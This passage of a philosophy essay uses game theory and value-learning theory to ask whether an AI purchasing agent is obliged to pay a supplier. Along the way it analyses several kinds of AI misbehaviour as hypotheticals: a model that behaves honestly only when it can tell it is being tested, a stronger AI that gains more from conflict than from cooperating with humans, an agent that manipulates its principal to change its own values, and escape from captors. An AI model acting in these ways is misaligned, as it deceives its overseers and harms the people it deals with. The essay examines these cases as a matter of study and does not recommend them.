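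The obligation would also survive retraining that replaced the agent's goals, as long as it was still the same agent and could still reflect. Retraining that removed its capacity to reflect would end the obligation, because it would no longer be the kind of agent that can have one. If a company built its purchasing agent without this capacity, then on Korsgaard's theory the agent would have no duty to pay, though the people who run the company would still have their own duties to the supplier.

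## Obligations from agreement between agents who want different things

On Korsgaard's theory, a purchasing agent that never reflects on its goals owes the supplier nothing. Basing obligations on agreement requires less of the agent. The supplier wants money and the paperclip version wants parts, so each gains from the deal even though they share no values and don't care about each other. If agents like these do better when they all keep their agreements, each might have a reason to keep its own.

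### Hobbes's Foole

Hobbes considered an objection to this idea in *Leviathan* (1651). His "Foole" accepts that it is often sensible for someone to make agreements, but thinks it is also sensible for him to break one whenever that benefits him. Hobbes replied that nobody survives for long without allies. Someone who breaks his word can find allies only among people who don't realise he does this, and it is foolish to count on their ignorance.

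This reply appeals to what the Foole wants, so a Humean can accept it. But it works only if the Foole can't be sure of getting away with it. We have assumed that the purchasing agent knows nobody will find out, so it doesn't have to count on luck.

Hobbes thought that where no government enforces agreements, it is unwise to act first, but that once the other side has done its part, you should do yours. Jean Hampton objected that if the second party has good reason to keep the agreement, the first can work this out and safely go ahead. Gregory Kavka replied that people are often too greedy or short-sighted to act in their long-term interest, so going first is still risky. An artificial agent might be less short-sighted, which would make it safer for the supplier to deliver first. But it might also be better at spotting the rare deals in which cheating is in its long-term interest.

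### A deal in which either side can cheat

Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier deal by post, and each has to act before it knows what the other has done. The supplier can send good parts or scrap, and the agent can send a valid payment or a worthless one. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
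| Agent cheats | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the supplier does, the agent gets 1/3 more by cheating, and the same is true of the supplier. But if both cheat, each gets 1/3, when each could have had 2/3.

Letting one side wait to see what the other does doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hume's story of two farmers, one with corn that is ripe today and the other with corn that will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither cares about the other, and whoever got help first would have no reason to return it. So they don't help each other, and both lose their harvests.

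Our original supplier is like the farmer who has to help first. If it delivers, it gets 2/3 when the agent pays and 0 when the agent doesn't. If it refuses the deal, it gets 1/3. So it should deliver only if it thinks the agent is at least as likely to pay as not.

### Repeated deals

The temptation to cheat is weaker if the two sides expect to trade again. Suppose each of them cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later deal. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next deal counts compared with the same payoff now. We can also think of δ as the chance that there will be a next deal. The agent can then expect

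- (2/3) + (2/3)δ + (2/3)δ² + … = (2/3)/(1 − δ) if it always cooperates, and
- 1 + (1/3)δ + (1/3)δ² + … = 1 + (δ/3)/(1 − δ) if it cheats now.

If we multiply both by (1 − δ), cooperating is at least as good when

2/3 ≥ (1 − δ) + δ/3, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

If the agent cheats, it gains 1/3 once and loses 1/3 in every later deal. When δ is 1/2, the agent can expect one more deal, so the gain equals the expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people have used this idea to explain why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

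So far we have assumed the supplier always notices when the agent cheats. If it notices only with probability m, the agent's expected loss from cheating shrinks in proportion, and cooperating is worthwhile only if m × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. When δ is 0.9, the supplier needs to notice at least one cheat in nine. If it never notices, no value of δ makes cooperating worthwhile, and the Foole is right that the agent does better by cheating.

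Agreements can also fail if both sides know when they will stop trading. Suppose the company has announced that it will shut the agent down after ten deals. In the tenth deal, neither side has any future trade to protect, so both cheat. Since they will cheat in the tenth deal whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. People don't usually behave like this. In long games with a known end, they cooperate about as much as in games of unknown length until the last few rounds. This can be reasonable, because even a small chance that the other side will reward cooperation may make it worth cooperating until near the end.

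But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation even when δ is high. If everyone else always cheats, an agent that cooperates only loses by it. And where repetition does work, the agent keeps its deals only because it wants more of them, which is the kind of cooperation Bostrom warned against relying on.

### Why it might pay to be trustworthy

David Gauthier wanted an answer to the Foole that would work even for a single deal. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) points out that the rationality of making an agreement doesn't settle whether it is rational to comply. His solution is to ask what kind of agent it is best to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves it best at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, provided it does better than it would if nobody cooperated, and protects itself against everyone else. We can call these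 two kinds of agent cheats and conditional cooperators.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out Gauthier's argument for the case in which everyone can see each other's dispositions. Nobody will cooperate with a known cheat, so a cheat gets 1/3 from every deal. A conditional cooperator gets 2/3 when it meets another conditional cooperator and 1/3 when it meets a cheat. If r is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, a conditional cooperator averages 1/3 + r/3, which is more than a cheat gets unless there are no other conditional cooperators.

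Real agents make mistakes about each other, and Gauthier's second argument allows for this with two more probabilities. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a cheat deceives a conditional cooperator. If neither happens, both agents get 1/3.

A conditional cooperator gains an extra 1/3 when it recognises another and loses 1/3 when a cheat takes it in. Its expected payoff is

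1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A cheat gains an extra 2/3 when it takes in a conditional cooperator, so its expected payoff is

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The conditional cooperator does better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which we can rearrange as

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, p/q must exceed 3 for them to do better than cheats. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a conditional cooperator gets about 0.43 on average while a cheat gets 0.40. If cheats become slightly more convincing and q rises to 0.3, the ratio falls to about 2.7 and cheats do better. Even when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, p must be more than twice q.

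The formula leaves out deals in which one conditional cooperator trusts another that doesn't trust it back. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by adding accidental exploitation of this general kind. Including such deals makes little difference with our payoffs. One side gets 1 and the other gets 0, so conditional cooperators average 1/2 in these deals, which is more than they would average if neither side had cooperated.

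A more serious objection is that the argument assumes r is fixed. Franssen thinks the argument may apply only to a single rational agent that joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing what kind of agent to be, r depends on what they choose. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, an agent does better as a conditional cooperator only if more than a third of the population are already conditional cooperators. Below that point, each agent does better as a cheat, so the population can stay dishonest even though everyone would gain if they all changed.

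A developer who releases one purchasing agent into a market full of existing software is quite like Franssen's single agent. But other developers will eventually respond, so it matters how a population gets past the first third. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis, offers one answer by replacing Gauthier's conditional cooperators with agents who follow social conventions. Established conventions help agents learn what others are disposed to do, and moral behaviour then develops through repeated dealings. This is plausible for traders who meet often, but it gives up Gauthier's aim of answering the Foole about a single deal.

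### From a useful disposition to an obligation

Conditional cooperators may also fail to cooperate with each other. If two of them will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, both could wait for the other to go first, and Gauthier's definition doesn't imply that either will. Mintoff considers defining a conditional cooperator as an agent that cooperates with other conditional cooperators, but that definition is circular. Richmond Campbell suggests defining it as an agent that cooperates with those who would return a favour if someone else went first. In our original case, the supplier has already gone first, so the purchasing agent only has to return the favour.

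It can be rational to have a disposition but irrational to act on it, though Gauthier argues otherwise. Suppose an eccentric pays you a million pounds to become disposed to burn a banknote every Friday. It may be rational to accept, but once you have the million, burning a banknote is a waste of money. Similarly, the paperclip version might have had good reason to become trustworthy before the supplier delivered, but no reason to pay afterwards.

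Gauthier could reply that an agent that reconsidered its disposition on Friday would never have got the million, because the eccentric would have foreseen that it would reconsider. This shows that it is better to be an agent that doesn't reconsider, but not that such an agent acts for a good reason when it burns the money. If the Humean view is right, what the agent has reason to do now depends on what it wants now and on what its act will achieve.

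An agent can avoid this problem by giving itself a final goal of keeping its word, as Bostrom suggested. But its reason to keep an agreement then comes from that goal, and the benefits of agreement only explain why the goal was worth acquiring.

Even if Gauthier is right about reasons, he still has to explain why they amount to moral obligations. According to Mintoff, Gauthier thinks we morally ought to do what we would agree to if we bargained rationally, from a rational starting position, with perfect information. It isn't obvious why an agreement we would have made, but didn't, should bind us. The purchasing agent, by contrast, made a real promise. Gauthier's view also makes the supplier's claim depend on what both sides stood to gain, so agents with nothing to offer may have no claim on anyone.

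### Readable code and copies of one model

Gauthier's argument works best for agents that can tell whether others will cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that firms and countries may be easier to judge than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public. Software could be easier still if it let others read its code. The chance that conditional cooperators recognize each other (p) would then rise towards 1, and the chance that a cheat exploits them (q) would fall towards 0, so even a few conditional cooperators might do better than cheats.

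Peter Danielson explored this with programs that could read and run one another before choosing what to do. Some pairs never reached a decision. If one program tries to match its opponent's choice and the other tries to do the opposite, both may calculate forever. But Danielson wrote a conditional cooperator that cooperated with copies of itself and cheated programs that always cheated.

He also wrote a program that did even better. It cooperated only with programs that would otherwise have cheated it, and it cheated those that cooperated with everyone. With our payoffs, it would get 1 from the latter, while Gauthier's conditional cooperator would get 2/3. So the disposition that has the highest payoff may require an agent to deal honestly with cautious partners but cheat trusting ones, such as a supplier that delivers to everyone without checking.

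A language model is also harder to read than one of Danielson's programs. A supplier could have all the model's weights and still not know whether the model would pay. The supplier might learn more by running the model through thousands of imaginary deals, but a model that could tell these from real ones might behave well only in the tests. An honest model and a cheat would then look much the same, and q would stay high.

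Suppose two copies of one model make a single deal, and each knows that the other will probably reason the same way. If c is the chance that both make the same choice, a copy can expect 2c/3 if it cooperates and (1 − c) + c/3 if it cheats. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when c is more than 3/4, and some philosophers conclude that the copy should then cooperate. Others object that its choice has no effect on what the other copy does, and that cheating gets it 1/3 more whatever the other copy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders.

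Whichever view is right, being copies of one model isn't enough for trust. All three versions of the purchasing agent could be copies whose instructions differ only in a line about profit, paperclips or harm. A supplier that recognised the model still wouldn't know which version it was dealing with. A good experience with version three might make the supplier more likely to trust the paperclip version, which would raise q.

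A trustworthy disposition also has to last until the payment is due. Suppose the supplier is 80% sure that the agent currently intends to pay, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that its developers will leave that intention alone until the parts arrive. If the supplier expects payment only when both conditions hold, the chance of payment is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low for the supplier to deliver. The agent and its operator then have a reason to make the promise hard to undo, perhaps by putting the money in an account that neither controls. This would protect the supplier if the agent were retrained, but only because the agent could no longer choose whether to pay.

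### When one side becomes stronger

All this assumes that the agent would rather cooperate than have both sides cheat. A more powerful agent might not. Suppose it can take parts by force, hack the supplier's systems or simply outlast it in a dispute. Let d be what the agent gets from each round of open conflict, and suppose its other payoffs stay the same. It was 1/3 before. The condition for repeated cooperation is now

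2/3 ≥ (1 − δ) + δd, or δ ≥ (1/3)/(1 − d), provided d is less than 1.

| Agent's payoff from conflict | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | None |

At 0.70, the agent does better in every round by fighting than by cooperating. It therefore has no reason to keep the bargain, however much it cares about the future.

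Becoming a conditional cooperator doesn't help here either, because an obligation that comes from mutual advantage lasts only as long as the advantage. By Gauthier's definition, such an agent cooperates only if it expects to get more by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated. Here it would get 2/3 by cooperating and 0.70 without cooperation, so it would fight without departing from its disposition.

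The two sides might still reach a different agreement, since conflict usually wastes something and cooperating gives them 4/3 in total. If the payoffs are sums of money, the supplier could lower its price so that the agent gets 0.80 and the supplier about 0.53. If cheating still brings the agent 1, the agent then has a reason to keep this bargain when δ is at least 2/3. So a stronger agent may still have a reason to keep some agreement, but it no longer has an obligation to pay what it originally promised, and the terms get worse for the supplier as the agent's power grows.

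Uncertainty about who is stronger can also help sustain cooperation. Suppose conflict gives the agent 0.90 if it wins and 0.10 if it loses. If it thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, its expected payoff from conflict is 0.70, and no bargain holds at the original terms. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, that payoff falls to 0.50 and cooperation is possible again.

An agent might also commit itself to keeping its bargains before it becomes strong. While it is weak, each deal is worth 1/3 more to it than conflict. Once it is strong, it gives up only 0.70 − 2/3, or 1/30, per round by keeping the bargain. If its suppliers refuse to deal with agents that would turn on them later, one early deal makes up for ten later rounds of restraint, ignoring discounting. The agent could therefore benefit from becoming one that keeps its promises even when it would gain more by fighting. But suppliers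 would have to be able to verify the change, and the agent would have to be unable to reverse it, while an agent powerful enough to win the conflict may also be able to rewrite its own goals.

### Legal rights for AI systems

The law could also change the payoffs. Hobbes thought people could escape the war of all against all by setting up a sovereign strong enough to enforce their agreements. If a court takes 0.20 from the agent in each round of conflict, the agent's payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and cooperation is worthwhile again when δ is at least 2/3.

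Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should give AI systems something to lose. They think humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other. A right not to suffer needless harm, like those some animals have, would do little to change this. They propose instead that AI systems be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Both sides could then gain much more from many small trades over a long period than from fighting.

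In our model, such rights could raise the agent's payoff from cooperating. A purchasing agent that owns nothing, and whose operator can delete it at any time, may get very little from keeping its promises. If it can keep its earnings and go to court when a supplier sends it scrap, it has more to gain from a system in which promises are kept. Suppose this raises its payoff from cooperation from 2/3 to 0.80. It then has a reason to cooperate when δ is at least 2/3, even if conflict would give it 0.70.

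This argument aims to keep humans safe, and it doesn't assume that AI systems are conscious or deserve rights. But it only works while the rights remain useful to the agent. An AI system that can own property might become rich, and might eventually be able to influence the courts or stop needing its trading partners. The rights could then help create the imbalance of power that makes the agreement fail. The law is also a product of cooperation, so it can't protect the supplier from an agent that is stronger than everyone who would enforce it.

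### Obligations that a community confers

Salib and Goldstein use legal rights to give AI systems a reason to cooperate, but a community might also give them obligations directly. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer to solve practical problems. On their view, we should ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, and we can answer without deciding whether it is really a person. We can also choose each right and responsibility separately, so an AI system might be able to make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote.

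Leibo and colleagues compare holding an AI agent liable to a practice in maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a series of companies. Courts can therefore treat the ship itself as the defendant and, if nobody defends it, can seize and sell it to pay for the damage. They can do this without thinking that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, a court could seize its funds or shut down its software.

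An obligation of this kind doesn't depend on the agent's desires. If the community holds purchasing agents responsible for their debts, the paperclip version owes the supplier as much as version three does. The obligation also survives retraining well, because the debt could belong to a registered identity, just as a claim against a ship can outlast a change of crew. Leibo and colleagues stress that a person in their sense must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. But if an AI agent, unlike a ship, could copy itself and move its funds to an unregistered copy, its creditors might still be able to identify the original agent but have nothing to seize.

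This view resembles Dannenberg's account of practices, but its pragmatism makes the power test harder to pass. Leibo and colleagues follow William James and would discard any distinction that makes no practical difference. Suppose an agent that owes money becomes so strong that nobody can make it pay. A pragmatist may wonder what difference it makes to say that the agent still owes the money. One answer is that the debt still affects how other people behave. They might refuse to trade with the agent, warn others about it, or collect the debt if it ever became weak. If even these responses became impossible, the obligation would be little more than a record of what the community used to expect.

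Leibo and colleagues treat moral language as a way of claiming that a norm is exceptionally important and applies very widely. The supplier can make that claim about debts, and its community may agree. But the norm can apply to the paperclip version without giving it any reason to comply except its wish to avoid the penalty, just as Foot argued that rules of etiquette can apply to people who have no reason to follow them.

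### Restraint without a bargain

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks for restraint that doesn't depend on a balance of power. He discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. You are trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow-moving aliens, who want their society to be very different from what you want for it. You could kill them all while escaping, and they couldn't stop you. Yudkowsky accepts that a nice person wouldn't kill them.

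The aliens have nothing to offer and can't retaliate, so there is no bargain here. Carlsmith suggests that being nice means giving some intrinsic weight to what others want. The aliens don't want to die, and this is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons might outweigh it. It doesn't follow that you should adopt their goals. You can leave them alone, or help them when you would give up little by doing so, and still prefer your own way of life.

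Carlsmith develops this with a story about humans who like paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend most of their money on paperclips, which they keep in their garages and gardens. This is no more their neighbours' business than a stamp collection would be, though the neighbours may find it a waste. He thinks we should distinguish disagreements about how people use what is theirs from killing, theft and other violations of the boundaries that let people with different values live together.

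The purchasing agent might owe the supplier payment for the parts, because otherwise it has just taken them. But the supplier can't demand that the agent want something better than paperclips. Agents can therefore share rules about promises and property without agreeing on what the world should be like. Some agents can't accept even these rules. An agent that wants every atom in the universe to be part of a paperclip would leave the supplier's factory alone only temporarily, if at all, because it wants to turn the factory into paperclips too.

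The people who like paperclips then become more productive and better organised than everyone else. Without cheating or coercing anyone, they gain a growing share of the economy's capital, and analysts expect that in a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith asks us to suppose that they will keep respecting other people's boundaries. He thinks that turning nearly all the resources within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

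The story doesn't explain why they would keep respecting those boundaries. On Gauthier's view, their reason to do so might disappear once nobody else could offer them anything better than conquest. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view that only hard power and ethics make a boundary hold. If the group has all the power, only its ethics can protect the people it could conquer, so they have to hope that it cares about them or their boundaries for their own sake.

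Carlsmith still thinks it is too early to give up on the practical benefits of cooperation. Humans and AI systems may go through periods when neither side can be confident of winning a conflict, and he is interested in arrangements that would give AI systems a reason to work with us from the start. He is also open to extending tolerance to AI systems that aren't conscious, partly because cooperation doesn't require the other side to have feelings.

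Version three of the purchasing agent already has some of the restraint he describes, so it might keep paying after it became strong enough to refuse, while the paperclip version would stop. But retraining could remove version three's concern for the supplier more easily than it could remove a weak agent's need for suppliers.

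## Giving an AI system the desires that duties would rest on

If developers can remove version three's concern for the supplier, they can presumably also give that concern to an agent that lacks it. On a desire-based theory, whoever builds a purchasing agent therefore partly decides what obligations the agent has, although making an agent have a desire is much harder than choosing one for it.

### Why nobody can write the goal out in code

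The value-loading problem is how to get the values we intend into an artificial agent as its own final goals. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) explains why Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to write human values directly into the agent's program. A programming language has no word for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, and the definition would have to reduce to mathematical operations and the contents of particular memory locations. Philosophers don't agree on how to define happiness or justice even in ordinary words.

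Petersen points out that even the seemingly easier goal of making paperclips is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, an agent that used up all the paper and all the people would defeat its own purpose. A programmer could show the agent a sample and tell it to make more like it, but would then have to say in which respects they should be alike.

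Version three's goal would be even harder to write out. Its programmer would have to decide whether paying a supplier a day late harms the supplier, whether it does so when the supplier is too rich to notice, and whether buying from one supplier harms its competitors.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use a thought experiment to show what might happen if we got the definition slightly wrong. An unstoppable genie will return in fifty years and make the whole universe follow whatever moral principles you give it, exactly as you state them. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one very pleasant experience forever. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the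 ground, because that is easier than satisfying their present desires, which conflict. Similarly, a very literal version three could deal with nobody so that it never harmed anyone it dealt with.

This worry about literal definitions now seems less pressing than it did in 2012. A purchasing agent that runs on a language model can use the word "harm" much as we do, without a programmer's definition. If you asked it whether dealing with nobody was a good way to treat suppliers well, it would probably say no. But, as with its explanations of promises, a sensible answer wouldn't show that it cared about treating them well, so we would still have to make that goal the agent's own.

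### An agent that is unsure what to want

Another approach is to let the agent learn what its goal should be. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, notes that a reinforcement learner tries to maximise its reward rather than what its designers wanted the reward to stand for. He proposes a value learner instead. This agent doesn't know which utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) it should maximise, but its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function.

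Until it knows more, the value learner averages over the candidates. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the formula, which we can write as

Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) × P(Uᵢ is the right function | w).

Here w is a way the world might turn out, and Uᵢ(w) is how good w would be according to candidate i. The learner multiplies each Uᵢ(w) by the probability that candidate i is the right one, given w, and adds up the results.

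Suppose our purchasing agent considers only two candidates, and that its probabilities are the same whether or not it pays.

| | Value if only profit counts | Value if only fair dealing counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 6 | 10 |
| Agent keeps the money | 10 | 0 |

At first it is 80% confident that only profit counts. Paying is then worth (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 10) = 6.8, and keeping the money is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it keeps the money. But then it sees the company's director apologise to another supplier for a missed payment and pay at once, although that supplier hadn't noticed. The agent thinks the chance of her doing this is 0.2 if she values only profit and 0.8 if she values only fair dealing. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that only profit counts falls to

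(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

Paying is now worth 8 and keeping the money 5, so the agent pays. It pays whenever its confidence in profit is below about 0.71.

The figures 0.2 and 0.8 assume that the director's conduct shows what the agent should value, and that honest payment is evidence of fair dealing. If the agent had thought a shrewd profit-seeker equally likely to apologise, both figures would have been 0.8. Its confidence in profit would have stayed at 80%, and it would have kept the money after watching the same scene. So the designers still have to supply a standard for updating, which Petersen, following Bostrom, calls the value criterion. Bostrom's example is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. An agent with this goal would try to learn about Bostrom, and would probably avoid hurting anyone in the meantime, since he is unlikely to have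 described values that favour doing so.

The standard also has to allow for the agent's own influence on the evidence. Once the agent is 50% confident in profit, it expects paying to be worth 8. If it got the director to write that only profit matters, and became certain that this was true, keeping the money would be worth 10 by its new values. An agent that judges its plans by the values it will have afterwards may therefore want to ask her leading questions. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* argues that a value learner has to judge its plans by its later values to behave sensibly. It adds that the agent can't simply overwrite its goal with an easier one, because its probabilities determine which observations can change the goal. This helps only if, under those probabilities, a statement that the agent coaxed out of the director is very weak evidence.

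Petersen calls the general danger "thinkful wishing", in which we change what we want to fit how things are, as when someone decides that the grapes they can't reach are probably sour. A value learner might likewise come to favour whichever candidate goal is easiest to achieve. This reverses wishful thinking, in which we believe that things are as we want them to be. A robot that wants to see paperclips might do the latter by taping a photograph of them over its camera.

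### Hume's dilemma for learners

It isn't clear that Dewey's agent learns what to want. The chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing itself that it does better if it keeps its queen. But it learned the queen's worth by the standard of winning, so it values the queen only as a means and would sacrifice it to win.

Petersen argues that a final goal can't have such a standard. Suppose the paperclip version changes its goal and comes to care about suppliers. If it made the change for a reason, paperclips must have fallen short of some standard it already accepted, and that standard was its real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary. A blow to the head might also improve someone's values, but we wouldn't say they had learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after Hume's view that beliefs alone can't give us new goals.

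The dilemma applies to the value learner. When the purchasing agent's confidence in profit fell from 80% to 50%, it still wanted to do whatever the criterion picked out. Its beliefs about what that was had changed, but it hadn't started to care about fair dealing for its own sake. Bostrom accepts that learning changes the agent's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself.

The agent's duties then depend on its desire to satisfy the criterion rather than on what it seems to want, since, on the Humean view, its reason to pay comes from that desire. If the criterion is the director's wishes, the agent has a reason to pay suppliers only while she wants them paid. The supplier matters to the agent as a means of satisfying the criterion, much as the queen matters to AlphaZero as a means of winning.

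### Filling in a vague goal

Petersen thinks people escape the dilemma. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge goes from hoarding money to spreading good cheer, and we think he has learned something. We could say he always wanted happiness and only found a better way to get it. But happiness is such a vague goal that working out how to get it is hard to separate from working out what it is. Some philosophers, called specificationists, therefore think that part of practical reasoning is making our vague goals more definite.

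Specifying an end also requires a standard, or one answer would be as good as another. Petersen's standard is coherence, which is how well all of an agent's beliefs and goals fit together, and any of them can be revised. If you want some grapes and believe they are out of reach, you can look for a ladder or stop wanting them, depending on what else you believe and want. He compares this to seating guests at a wedding. Some pairs get along better than others, and you can move anyone to make the whole arrangement work as well as possible.

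In 2016, Petersen said that coherence could guide an agent's reasoning but was too formal to be a goal itself. By 2020, he allowed that maximal coherence might be the agent's one fixed final goal, which seems to concede the dilemma. He adds that no agent can seek coherence for its own sake, since it needs some goals to make coherent. This is surely right, because an agent that wanted only coherence could achieve it by wanting nothing else. But then the goals an agent starts with largely determine which goals it ends up with. If the paperclip version starts by wanting paperclips, coherence may help it decide whether staples count as paperclips, but needn't make it care about suppliers. Petersen recognises this, and cites Gibbard's coherent Caligula as a reason to doubt that coherence is enough for ethics.

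Coherence might do more to help an agent understand the people it works for. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people hold many of their values because of more basic ones, so we can infer someone's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If the director insists on paying her staff on time because she thinks people should be able to rely on her, the agent can infer that she would want suppliers paid on time too, even if the question has never come up. Such inferences would help a value learner satisfy its criterion, but wouldn't make the director's values its own final goals.

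### Blending simple rewards

Petersen suggests starting a coherent agent with many simple goals that together point to a complex one. His first example is a frog that snaps at a small dark thing flying past. We can't tell whether its brain is representing a fly, food or just a moving spot. If the frog also needed to detect warmth, a buzz and the right smell before it snapped, it would be more natural to say it was after flies. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for seeing paperclips might be after pictures of them. If its reward also depended on feeling wire going in and hearing finished clips land on the pile, it would more plausibly want paperclips.

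The goals have to be able to conflict, or the agent won't need to work out what lies behind them. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen makes up these scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if Raiffa gives the three considerations weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if the weights are 3, 3 and 4. People agonise over such choices because they think one way of balancing their aims would be better but don't know which. Petersen takes this to show that they have a further, more complex goal, such as happiness, which they are still trying to specify.

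A developer could reward the purchasing agent for bank records of payment, suppliers who come back, clean audits and a lack of complaints. To balance these rewards, the agent might arrive at the idea of dealing fairly, or at the idea of seeming to deal fairly, which would account for the same rewards. Petersen admits that nobody knows which simple goals to mix or in what proportions, and he calls this the recipe problem. Cooks can work out a recipe by trial and error, but with a superintelligence we may not survive the first error. We could survive more failed attempts with a purchasing agent, but we would learn only from the failures that somebody detects.

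### From one's later selves to everyone

Petersen has a more ambitious argument that a superintelligence might become ethical even if nobody gave it ethical goals. It has six steps, and he thinks Bostrom is committed to the first five:

1. Most final goals are too vague to act on as they stand.
2. So an agent has to learn what its goal really is.
3. The best way to do this is to make its beliefs and goals coherent.
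4. A coherent agent has to be consistent with the goals it will have later, or it will be at war with itself.
5. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's later self and a separate successor that pursues the same goal. The agent has to be consistent with its successors too.
6. The same holds in the other direction. The agent is itself a successor of the people who made it, so their goals bear on what its own goal is.

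An agent that had to make paperclips would therefore ask why its designers wanted them, and learn that they wanted to hold paper together. It would then make useful paperclips and leave the paper and the people alone. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on the owner of an office supply store, the agent would see that other people had shaped the scientist's goals too. It would find no sharp line between the scientist's goals and everyone else's, and would have to fit them all together. Petersen thinks it plausible that fitting together the goals of all creatures just is ethical reasoning.

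The result resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Petersen gives his argument only about a 30% chance of being right about superintelligences in general, because each step is plausible but all six have to be true. For example, if each step had an 82% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be about 30%.

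The step from later selves to other agents is less plausible. Petersen relies on Parfit, who argued that the distinction between one person and another isn't as deep as we think. Henry Sidgwick had thought it fundamental, and many people agree because I get something back when I make a sacrifice for my later self, but not when I make one for you. Software that can duplicate itself does make it harder to say who gets anything back. But two things can be different without a sharp line between them, as night and day are.

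The supplier is also clearly a different agent. Petersen argues that a copy counts as the agent's successor because it pursues the same goal, and the supplier doesn't want paperclips. If sharing a goal is what connects an agent with its later selves, then agents that want something else are separate from it. Petersen replies that an agent still working out its goal can't yet say which other agents share it. This may be true of an agent with no idea what it wants, but the paperclip version can be unsure about staples and still be sure that its goal isn't to pay the supplier's staff.

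Turning from successors to predecessors raises another difficulty. The version that wants paperclips has a reason to make sure its successors want them too, because they will then make more. Adopting its designers' goals wouldn't help in this way. Owen Wingrave knew exactly what his soldier ancestors had wanted for him, but this gave him no desire to join the army. Petersen's point is better when limited to gaps in the goal. An agent that can't tell whether a useless clip counts as a paperclip could sensibly ask what its designers had in mind.

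Even if the whole argument worked, an agent that weighed everyone's goals impartially might not keep its promises. It might give the money it had promised the supplier to someone who needed it more.

### Goals too simple to need learning

Petersen admits an exception to his argument. Perhaps someone could specify a paperclip completely, by its alloy, shape and size to within a given tolerance, and build an agent to make as many of these as possible. This agent wouldn't need to learn what its goal was, so his argument wouldn't apply to it, and he says we would be in serious trouble. He is inclined to think, though he doesn't rely on this, that nothing with so simple a goal could be superintelligent, because the wide range of means it would have to understand might itself make the goal complex.

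The exception may apply to ordinary agents. If version one's goal is for its operator to profit, it has to work out what profit is, over what period and at what risk, but it has almost nothing to work out if its goal is for the number in a certain bank account to be as high as possible. A company might prefer the bank account goal because it is easy to measure. Petersen thinks a precise goal must be worse than a deliberately vague one, since our own values are neither simple nor precise, though he admits that giving a powerful agent a vague goal on purpose seems unwise.

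### How developers instil values now

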